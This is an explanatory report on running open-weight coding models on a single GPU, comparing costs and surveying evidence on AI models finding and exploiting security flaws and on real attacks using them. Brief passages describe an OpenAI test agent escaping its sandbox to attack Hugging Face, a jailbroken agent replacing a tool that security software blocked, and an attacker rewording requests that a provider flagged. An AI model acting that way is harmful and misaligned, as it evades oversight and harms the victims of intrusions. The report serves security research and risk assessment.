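Other users want a tool that no company can change or take away. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, quotes a warning that critical infrastructure cannot rely only on closed models that "might be withdrawn without notice". Raschka's *Using Local Coding Agents* mentions that Anthropic had limited its best model's performance for research on language models, and recommends getting used to open-weight models as a backup. Prices can also change. *Getting ready for local inference* (2026) is by a programmer who was a satisfied GitHub Copilot subscriber until the service raised its prices and announced billing by use.

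Someone who runs a model on their own GPU takes on work that a provider would otherwise do, such as choosing the inference software, a compressed version of the model and the context size, and fixing whatever breaks.

### A graphics card against a metered service

Suppose a programmer already owns a desktop computer and adds a $3,000 graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The card lasts three years, at 250 working days a year, and has no resale value afterward. The computer draws 600 watts while working, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Qwen3.8-27B reads 1,000 tokens per second and writes 50. AMD reports writing speeds of up to 51.8 tokens per second on one of its 32 GB cards.

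In a typical session, the agent calls the model 100 times while its context grows evenly from zero to 60,000 tokens. The prompts add up to 3 million tokens, but only 60,000 are new, and the service can read the rest from its cache. The model writes 30,000 tokens in total.

The table compares two metered services. The Opus prices are the list prices in Jain's study, with the rate for text cached for five minutes. MiniMax M3 is a large open-weight model that its maker also sells as a service. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) lists its prices, and the example assumes a 90% discount on M3's cached text. M3 scores 59.0% on the original SWE-Bench Pro, close to Qwen3.8-27B's 61.7%.

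| Part of the session | Tokens | Claude Opus 5.5 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text from the cache | 2.94 million | $0.588 | $0.088 |
| New prompt text | 60,000 | $0.300 | $0.018 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.600 | $0.036 |
| Total | | $1.488 | $0.142 |

Caching makes the metered service much cheaper. At the full input price of $4 per million tokens, the Opus session would cost $12.60, so the cache saves 88%. Peng and colleagues measured almost the same saving, 88.6%, for a developer who used earlier Opus models for four weeks.

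The local session takes 11 minutes and uses about 2 cents of electricity, so nearly all its cost is the card. Compared with Opus, the card pays for itself after about 2,050 sessions, or just under three per working day. If half the local sessions fail and the programmer repeats them with Opus, breaking even takes between five and six local sessions per day. Compared with MiniMax M3, it takes 33 per working day, which would keep the card running for six hours. For a programmer who only wants a cheap model of this quality, renting one is usually the better choice.

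The calculation leaves out the programmer's time, which can easily outweigh the other costs. At $60 an hour, ten minutes spent on a bad patch cost $10, about what seven successful local sessions save compared with Opus. Peng and colleagues give some idea of the risk, although they studied one developer and a much larger open-weight model on four data-centre GPUs. Repairs made up 75% of that developer's commits (saved changes) with the open-weight model and 46% with Opus.

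### Which work suits which model

The evidence favours giving a local model short, fully described jobs that are easy to check. LeadDev lists code completion, tidying code, documentation, writing tests and light debugging. Georgi Gerganov, who created the inference program llama.cpp, said he used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for "small mundane tasks" in maintaining software (quoted in Willison, 2026). Pedal Assist Coding's *2026 Local Models* (2026) recommends local models for analysing code rather than writing it, because they were not quite good enough at writing the kind of mobile app its author builds.

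Frontier models are better for long tasks, vague requests and unfamiliar tools. The three strongest models in Bantel and colleagues' study got only 11 of 21 parallel programs right with the newest and least documented framework, compared with 17 of 21 with the most familiar one.

Splitting a job between a frontier model and a local one is worthwhile only if the part handed over is large compared with the work of explaining and checking it. Atomic Object's *A Hybrid Approach to Agentic Development with Local Models* recommends that a frontier model plan the features and a local one build them. In its test, each model separately built the same small web application. Both versions worked the first time, and the Opus version cost about $4, so there was more to save than in Jain's 14-cent tasks. But the test did not cover the recommended split, because neither model handed work to the other.

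The reverse arrangement, in which a small model explores the project first and frontier models then make the repairs, has stronger evidence. In *Scrouting* (2026), cited by Jain, this arrangement solved 159 of 266 tasks, compared with 158 for the best frontier model alone, and cost about a fifth as much per solved task.

If code or data may not leave the machine, the user has to break the job into small parts, spell out the conventions and write tests before the local model starts, which a frontier model would otherwise do.

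## How good are they at finding and exploiting security flaws?

Single-GPU models recognise many security flaws in short pieces of code. They are less reliable at finding flaws in large programs and weak at multi-step attacks. The most alarming results for open-weight models, including working attacks on the Firefox browser in autumn 2026, come from models that need a server.

"Hacking ability" covers at least four skills, and a model can have one without the others:

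- recognising a flaw in a given piece of code
- finding a flaw in a large codebase when nobody has said where to look
- writing an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to attack the system
- carrying out a long attack on a network, moving from one computer to the next

### Recognising a flaw in a given function

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model available only to selected organisations. Its best-known find was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One function copied data from a network message into a fixed-size area of memory without checking that the data would fit. An oversized message could overwrite the neighbouring memory and let an outsider take over the machine.

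AISLE, a security firm with its own AI system for finding flaws, tested whether only a frontier model could recognise this one. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the faulty function to eight cheaper models, and all eight found the flaw in a single answer. Three of them fit on a gaming card at 4 bits: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-20b eight months earlier, so it could not have learned about the flaw in training.

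Fort made the task easy by picking out the function in advance and telling the models that the data came from the network. The workstation model gpt-oss-120b also fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the related system OpenBSD, but none of the three single-GPU models did. Gemma 4 31B traced how the program would crash but did not find the cause, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this test with six models, running each model three times on each version. They identified the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. In these false reports, some models gave technically wrong arguments for how an attacker could get around the check added by the repair.

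### What false alarms do to a search

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of which has a flaw. A model flags every real flaw and, as in Fort's test, two-thirds of the sound functions. It will flag the faulty function and 999 × 2/3 = 666 others. If each flag takes half an hour to check, a person needs about eight working weeks to get through them all, and any single flag has a 1 in 667 chance of being real. In general:

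share of flags that are real = real flaws flagged ÷ (real flaws flagged + sound functions × false-alarm rate)

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 999 sound functions | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 666 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 100 | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |

The false-alarm rate for ordinary code is probably lower than two-thirds. The repaired function looks almost the same as the faulty one, and Fort suspects that the prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws. But flaws are so rare that even a 1% rate would produce ten false alarms for each real flaw found.

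Running the model several times and taking the majority answer can correct only errors that vary from run to run. In all three runs, gpt-oss-20b wrongly reported that the repaired function was vulnerable, so a majority vote would have kept the false alarm.

### Finding a flaw in a large codebase

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether models could find the flaw without being shown which function contained it. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole FreeBSD file, eight times each. GPT-5.4 named the faulty function as its main finding twice. Claude Opus 4.6 named it seven times, but each time reported something else first. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 never named it. When given only the function, all three closed models identified the flaw every time.

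Semgrep did not test any of Fort's three single-GPU models, but its results show how much he had helped them. Even the best closed models publicly available in April 2026 did poorly when given the whole file.

Fort took up the same problem with a simple scanner that needs nobody to pick out the function. As Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes it, the scanner takes every file in a project through three stages:

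1. A model writes a briefing on the file, noting for example where outside data enters.
2. A second call uses the briefing to look for flaws.
3. Several rounds of review question each finding and search the rest of the code for evidence against it.

He ran the scanner three times on the faulty FreeBSD file, which has 1,653 lines, and three times on the repaired one. The table compares the results with those for the function alone.

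| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: repair accepted | Whole file with scanner: flaw found | Whole file with scanner: repair accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (workstation) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The scanner eliminated gpt-oss-20b's false alarms, but both single-GPU models now missed the real flaw at least once. Three runs are too few to tell how often false alarms or misses would happen.

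Fort also scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, using the small closed model GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings passed the review stage. AISLE checked the 30 to 40 most promising ones with stronger tools and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another, a 26-year-old memory error. gpt-oss-20b later found that error in all three runs on the same file. Together, the scans and tests cost less than $100. Fort expects such a simple scanner to miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE's full system has found.

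The most useful test for single-GPU models is *System Over Model, Tested*, in which the security researcher clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files, or 20,000 lines. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner reported 30 flaws after an hour. The researcher checked all 30 against the code and found one real defect. It wasn't the famous flaw, which the model had rejected by citing a length check that the code does not contain. With gpt-oss-20b, the scanner reported 21 flaws. It dropped the famous one because the model described it correctly in only one of three review rounds and gave inconclusive answers in the other two.

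Both misses were partly due to chance. When the researcher ran Gemma 4 31B on the faulty file 17 more times, including five with a 4-bit version on a local machine, it found the flaw every time. With gpt-oss-20b, the finding was kept in 11 of 14 repeated reviews. Because the scanner reads each file separately, these reruns are a fair guide to the results of another full scan.

The false alarms were harder to get rid of. The researcher added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point an attacker could reach. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's from 21 to 4. It also kept the famous flaw in all five trials in which the researcher included it. A person still has to check the remaining findings, but checking five takes an afternoon.

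False-alarm rates appear to depend heavily on the instructions. When the same researcher tested five local models without hints, four of them, including gpt-oss-20b, accepted the repaired function. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, rejected it once and then accepted it six times in a row. The two-thirds rate in the example above therefore applies to one prompt and one difficult function, not to small models in general.

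Scores on public code can also overstate what a model would find in private code. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source projects and asked the large open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model recalled contributed to about 80% of its successes, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

### Turning a flaw into a working attack

A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a model that can write one can also filter out its own false alarms. Single-GPU models can partly do this. In tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B triggered known flaws in most of its runs, but making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it.

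In Fort's first test, models including all three that run on a single GPU also described how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their plans were broadly sensible, although gpt-oss-20b's relied partly on system functions that do not exist. None of the models found the trick Mythos had used to get around a shortage of space. Fort did not run any of the plans.

TrustedSec, a security firm that carries out simulated attacks for clients, had six models attack a running copy of Juice Shop, a web shop built with deliberate flaws for training. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) describes the test. Five of the models were small enough to run on a gaming card. The models each attempted eight tasks 100 times, for 4,800 runs in total, with two simple tools and five to ten turns.

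The models reliably produced a standard attack that gets past a login form. In a harder version, the form rejected any input that did not look like an email address. Most models that passed the easier version failed this one because they could not work out why the form rejected their input.

The models did worse on tasks with many dependent steps. McGrath originally included three that required extracting data from the shop's database piece by piece, but he dropped them after Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer in his earlier tests, failed all 256 attempts. He had also dropped gpt-oss-20b from the tests because it could not call tools reliably, even though it had easily spotted the FreeBSD flaw.

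McGrath regards his pass rates as a lower bound because he kept the tool descriptions minimal. But all six models could already list typical flaws in Juice Shop, which they would not be able to do for a company's private website.

His records also show how easily such tests can mislead. One task required the model to forge a login token, but it counted as solved if the shop returned certain users' email addresses. Qwen3.5-27B passed 28 times and the larger Nemotron 69 times, always by getting the addresses in an easier way. Forging the token was impossible with the tools provided, and no model did it in 681 runs.

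*How Good Is Qwen 3.8 For Cybersecurity?* (Veiseh, 2026) reports that a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, found 45 flaws in three runs on a single local GPU, at about $1.14 each. MindFort, a security firm that sells AI agents for testing websites, ran the test on a version of the model whose refusals had been removed. A flaw counted only if a separate model, GPT-5.5, could reproduce it.

| Model | Class | Confirmed flaws | High or critical severity | Share |
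|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 87 | 40 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 68 | 38 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 45 | 19 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | single-GPU | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight, needs a server | 41 | 22 | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight, needs a server | 25 | 15 | 60% |

Qwen3.8-27B found as many flaws as GPT-5.5 but fewer than half as many serious ones. Of its other findings, 20 were low severity and 16 were medium. Veiseh explains that serious findings usually require combining several weaknesses over a long session, and that a small local model loses track sooner. Qwen3.8-27B also used only 6.85 million tokens, about 3% of what GPT-5.6 Sol used, and might have found more if it had continued.

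The total number of flaws is a poor measure of attacking skill. By that count Qwen3.8-27B beats GLM-5.3, which found more serious flaws and wrote working browser exploits in other tests. The benchmark is also MindFort's own, and the company has a commercial reason to conclude that a model needs a good scaffold. Still, MindFort's tests of Qwen3.8-27B and TrustedSec's tests of older models both found that small models can carry out simple attacks cheaply but have trouble with chained attacks.

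### What large open-weight models can exploit

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, almost as many as Mythos Preview with 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). In July 2026, before GLM-5.3 was released, Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, had said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

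GLM-5.3 had not caught up with the newest closed models. On the same benchmark, ExploitBench, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for the later Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These scores are much higher than 50 out of 410 (about 12%), presumably because they include credit for partial progress.

The Firefox attacks come from an Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026). Firefox's code is public, so a fix is often visible online before users receive it in an update. During that interval, known as the patch gap, anyone can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using. The researchers had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases, and it built a working exploit for each one, for roughly $1,000 apiece.

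*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed an attack on Firefox. The model received a Firefox version and the public code changes made since its release. It had to identify which changes were security fixes, choose flaws that worked together and get past the browser's layers of protection. The finished attack could read any file on a computer whose user opened a certain web page. Developing the attack took 12 to 48 hours for each Firefox release, and the releases dated from 17 September to 26 October 2026.

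GLM-5.3 could not build a full attack just by studying the repairs. To break out of the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, it also had to rediscover an unpublished flaw each time. The same flaw seems to have helped in all six successes, so they are less independent than they look. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of work.

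Closed models could already exploit the patch gap. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them. This result cannot be ranked against Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted individual patches and Epoch AI counted whole releases.

### Long attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two large open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

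One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as analysing a program without its source code or breaking weak encryption. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for technical people without security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

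The other part tested whole attacks on simulated company networks. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then got no further. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released. SC Media reports that Mythos had become the first model to complete both of AISI's networks.

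| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack with 100 million tokens | $46 | $85 | $1.19 | $85 |
| Average narrow task that both models in the pair always solved | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

AISI concludes that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result the weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model could stall from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble with long tasks in general. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so attacking a real, well-guarded company would be harder. However, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

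GLM-5.3 later got further in Irregular's tests, completing 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The model moved from an initial foothold to protected services and coordinated work on several machines. Kimi K3 had been the first open-weight model to complete a scenario, in August. The closed GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a different test.

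In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the lag from many tests together. They used the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index for security skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
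| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch AI's figure shows a longer lag for open models than AISI's, but much of the difference is because AISI counted the months up to the open model's release, while Epoch AI counted up to October. When it was released in August, GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The US standards institute NIST also put it about four months behind, according to The Straits Times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an earlier estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research. Lyptus also found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling in about that time, so open models could manage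 tasks roughly half as long.

### How soon could these abilities reach a gaming card?

None of the open-weight models in these network and browser tests fits on a single consumer GPU. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, 40 billion of them active per token, according to goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026). At 4 bits, the weights would take up about 377 GB. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion weights (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*) and would need 160 GB, the combined memory of five of the largest gaming cards. Anthropic had GLM-5.3-Flash combine two known flaws into a working Chrome exploit. According to Kumari, this took eight hours and $20.40 in fees, with 20 minutes of human attention.

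On coding and general tests, single-GPU models have matched closed models after roughly 5 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's security score lies between those of closed models from March and April 2026. If security followed the same pattern, a model running on a gaming card would reach GLM-5.3's level between August 2026 and April 2027, as a rough forecast. Qwen3.8-27B had not reached that level in August, judging by how few serious flaws it found compared with GPT-5.5.

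Security skills also seem to spread more slowly than others. Large open-weight models trail by three to four months in general, but by six to seven on Epoch AI's security index. If single-GPU models also need three extra months, the window moves to between November 2026 and July 2027. If their lag doubles instead, the window runs from January 2027 to April 2028. A reasonable guess is therefore between early 2027 and spring 2028, though this rests on scores that combine many skills. Small models could take longer than the average score suggests to become able to build a browser exploit over two days, because the task requires detailed knowledge of the browser and few mistakes over a long session.

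Targeted training could give small models these abilities sooner. Anyone with access to a server can record GLM-5.3's successful attacks and train a small model on them, without a closed model as a teacher. In ordinary programming, two of the three specialised models that Shen and colleagues trained this way matched their much larger teacher. None of the studies above tested this with attacks, so it is unclear whether a small model could also learn to recover when a step fails.

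Speed would not be much of an obstacle. AISI's Opus runs cost only 85 cents per million tokens, far below the normal price for new text, so most of the 100 million tokens must have come from the cache. A gaming card running Qwen3.8-27B at the speed assumed earlier for a coding session would process that many tokens in about six hours, if its cache worked as well as it did in AISI's runs and the context stayed short.

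## What misuse has been recorded, and what would go unseen?

Spies and criminals have used open-weight models in real attacks since at least July 2025. In August and September 2026, one campaign used them to break into ten organisations. Investigators have not shown that the attacker in any of the cases below ran a model on a gaming card, but outsiders are also least likely to notice a model on a private machine.

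The evidence varies in strength. Here, a *crime* is an attack on real victims for which investigators recovered malware, files or logs. A *prototype* is attack software that researchers built and tested in a laboratory. A *vendor's claim* is based mainly on a security company's own account.

### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, found emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official. The attachment contained LAMEHUG, a program that recorded details of the infected computer, copied documents from three common folders and sent everything to the attackers. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, links the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group under Russian special services.

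LAMEHUG contained descriptions of these jobs in ordinary language and had a model turn them into commands. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. At 4 bits this model fits on a 24 GB gaming card, but LAMEHUG reached it through a service hosted by Hugging Face, and a hosted service can log such requests and cut them off. The attack hardly depended on AI, because the model wrote one-line Windows commands that any administrator could have written.

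A month later the security firm ESET announced that it had found what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used gpt-oss-20b, another model small enough to run on a gaming card. It turned out to be a prototype from New York University. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, where ESET found it. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) records that nobody used it maliciously.

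The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model on each infected computer to write new code that surveys the machine, picks out valuable files and then encrypts, steals or destroys them. The model also drafts the ransom note. The researchers used only open-weight models, partly because commercial providers block such requests and can suspend the account. The prototype covers only the middle of a ransomware attack. It starts on a computer that someone has already infected, and it does not hide from security software, spread to other machines or negotiate a payment.

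### Attacks with large open-weight models in 2026

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who used the names knaithe and KnYuan and directed a DeepSeek agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent searched the internet for vulnerable servers, downloaded published attack code and tried it without further instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). Every autonomous attack failed. The attacker also targeted more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks succeeded.

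Other attackers soon did much better with Cairn, an open-source program that lets a model carry out an intrusion in a loop, one action at a time. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports Unit 42's finding that Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, often after typing little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. They broke into or took data from ten of them. GLM-5.2 ran 13 of the operations, and two DeepSeek V4 models ran the other 12. At an American teachers' union, the attackers reached more than a million member records. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team carried out all the operations.

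The agents mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and old, unpatched flaws. They also had some human help, since one task came with addresses and shared passwords that someone had gathered beforehand. Unit 42 concludes that AI increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication.

In a third crime, an agent running on DeepSeek Flash spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecom company and 13 organisations that the company hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that when security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement. The security firm Malbear Labs recovered more than 70 session transcripts, so the attack is well documented, but the size of the theft is less certain. The agent reported reaching what Malbear described as millions of patient records, and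 Malbear did not say whether any victim had confirmed this.

Deepwatch, another security firm, attributes a campaign against government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan to suspected Chinese state hackers, who reportedly used DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan and Claude Code to run commands. This is best treated as a vendor's claim.

The models named in these 2026 cases are too large to run on a gaming card. Attackers may have chosen them partly for their price. Hosted DeepSeek models were very cheap in the UK institute's network tests, so a criminal who can use one saves little money by running a weaker model at home, and secrecy would be a better reason to switch.

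Small models may already be good enough for simple break-ins. In a case from June 2026, a low-skilled attacker used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies. Uren argues in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that a local Qwen 3.6 could now do the same job, though this is an opinion rather than a test result. Small models struggled with chained attacks in McGrath's and Veiseh's tests, so Uren's claim is more plausible for break-ins that use default passwords than for long intrusions.

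The insurer Resilience goes further in *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* (2026), arguing that failed attempts with Qwen3.8-27B cost almost nothing, because an unattended agent can keep trying all night for the price of electricity. But retries help only with tasks that a model can sometimes do, as the pass@100 results for coding showed. Also, in the company's own claims data, AI still adds to losses mainly by helping criminals deceive people.

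### Black October

In the third week of October 2026, so many serious software flaws became public that security workers began speaking of "Black October". The worst were two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The pair, known as PHP2Shell, let an outsider take control of a server. The US National Security Agency urged site owners to install the fix at once or go offline, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. Several European governments took websites down.

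Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that details of the flaws leaked more than 12 hours before the fix was due. The internet company Cloudflare later detected millions of attempts to exploit them. In the same week, GitLab and Oracle fixed critical flaws in their software, and browser makers learned of eight secret keys from an Indian certificate authority, eMudhra, that were at most three digits long when they should have had 116 digits.

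Where the finder is known, the discoveries were made with closed models. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that the company Calif found PHP2Shell with OpenAI's frontier models, and that Google's Wiz also found it with in-house models. Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude's help. eMudhra said only that someone had "possibly" used AI to find its keys.

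A hacking case reported that week may have a closer link to open-weight models. Reuters described a criminal whose agents had broken into more than 100 companies. According to Mehr News Agency's *هوش مصنوعی یک تنه بیش از ۱۰۰ شرکت را هک کرد*, which relays the Reuters story, the researcher Snorre Fagerland found the criminal while searching the web for accidentally exposed copies of Cairn. The attackers in Unit 42's case ran Cairn with open-weight models, but the use of Cairn alone does not show which model this criminal used.

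Attackers could also have used an open-weight model to turn the leaked PHP details into a working attack. Epoch AI's Firefox study shows that GLM-5.3 can extract a lot of information from a published fix. There is no public evidence that anyone did this with PHP, and nothing links Black October to a single-GPU model.

The effect on the number of successful attacks is also disputed. In The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, argues that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. In the same article, Cloudflare's chief executive expects weekly emergencies for a couple of years. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely believed that the release of GLM-5.3 had changed little.

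### Why so few cases come to light

Investigators learned about the models in these cases in very different ways, and often by luck.

| Case | Grade | How outsiders identified the model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | crime | CERT-UA analysed the malware |
| PromptLock | prototype | ESET analysed a file the researchers had uploaded |
| DeepSeek agent on Telegram | crime | the agent accidentally opened its own files to the internet |
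| Cairn campaign | crime | Unit 42 had access to Cairn's records of the operations |
| Attack on the European telecom | crime, theft unconfirmed | Malbear found an unprotected folder |

In the Telegram case, the agent had started a file server in its home directory. A Unit 42 director told IT Brew that his team could then read the attacker's configuration files and chat logs. Malbear came across its folder during a routine search for exposed directories, and Fagerland's search for open copies of Cairn found about a dozen malicious users. All three methods rely on attackers being careless, so the sample leaves out criminals who set up a firewall properly.

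The provider of a closed model has another source of evidence, because every request passes through its servers. Resilience recounts how Anthropic stopped a Chinese espionage campaign in September 2025 in which Claude Code did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets. Anthropic could see the traffic and close the accounts. Google also publishes reports on attackers' use of AI, including a case in which it may have prevented a mass attack. Published cases are therefore heavily skewed towards closed models.

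Provider logs do not guarantee that misuse is detected, though. Uren counts ten flagged policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions from the break-ins at 14 companies. The attacker reworded the flagged requests and continued.

A short calculation shows how little an empty record proves. Suppose a share *s* of all attacks with local models comes to light, each independently of the others. If there were *N* such attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them is:

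(1 − s)^N

For each assumed share of attacks that get recorded, the table gives the largest number of attacks that could happen with at least a 5% chance that none is recorded. The shares are examples, because nobody knows the real one.

| Share that comes to light | Attacks that could have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 2% | 148 |
| 1% | 298 |

An empty record would be fairly good evidence that almost nothing had happened if half of all cases surfaced, but it would be compatible with hundreds of attacks if only one in a hundred did.

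The calculation concerns the model rather than the damage, since victims usually notice encrypted files or stolen money whatever software the attacker used. A large increase in attacks with local models should therefore show up in insurance claims and police reports, even if nobody could identify the model. Resilience, which expects such an increase, said in August 2026 that it did not yet have the claims data to prove one.

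The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is for a victim to identify the model behind an attack. The company had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent, but SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reported at the time that the model was unknown. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) explains that the attack came from an OpenAI test that had escaped its sandbox and that the test used closed models. Outsiders might still not know this without OpenAI's account.

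### What investigators could still find

A local model leaves traces on the computer that runs it. The weights are a file of many gigabytes, and scaffolds commonly save each session. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who copied the agents onto someone else's server, where the owner downloaded the whole working directory. It held the attacker's prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning, including a request for Claude to edit a résumé with his full name and location. An agent with a local model could leave the same kind of log, but the police would have to reach the machine before its owner deleted the log.

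Malware can also reveal that it uses a model. A program like LAMEHUG or PromptLock contains its instructions to the model and has to contact a server that runs the model. Raz and colleagues recorded the signs that their prototype left on the computer and the network, reasoning that its behaviour is easier to recognise than code that changes with every run.

Download records would help much less. Resilience reports that people downloaded Qwen3.8-27B three million times in its first three days, and anyone can pass on a copy.

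### Model servers open to anyone

An attacker can avoid leaving logs with a provider or a suspicious file on their own computer by using a model on a stranger's computer. Many people run local models with a program called Ollama, which by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Some owners change that setting and, knowingly or not, let anyone on the internet use their model.

*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Most were unreliable, and more than a third appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Roughly 5,000 had capable models and an average uptime of 87%.

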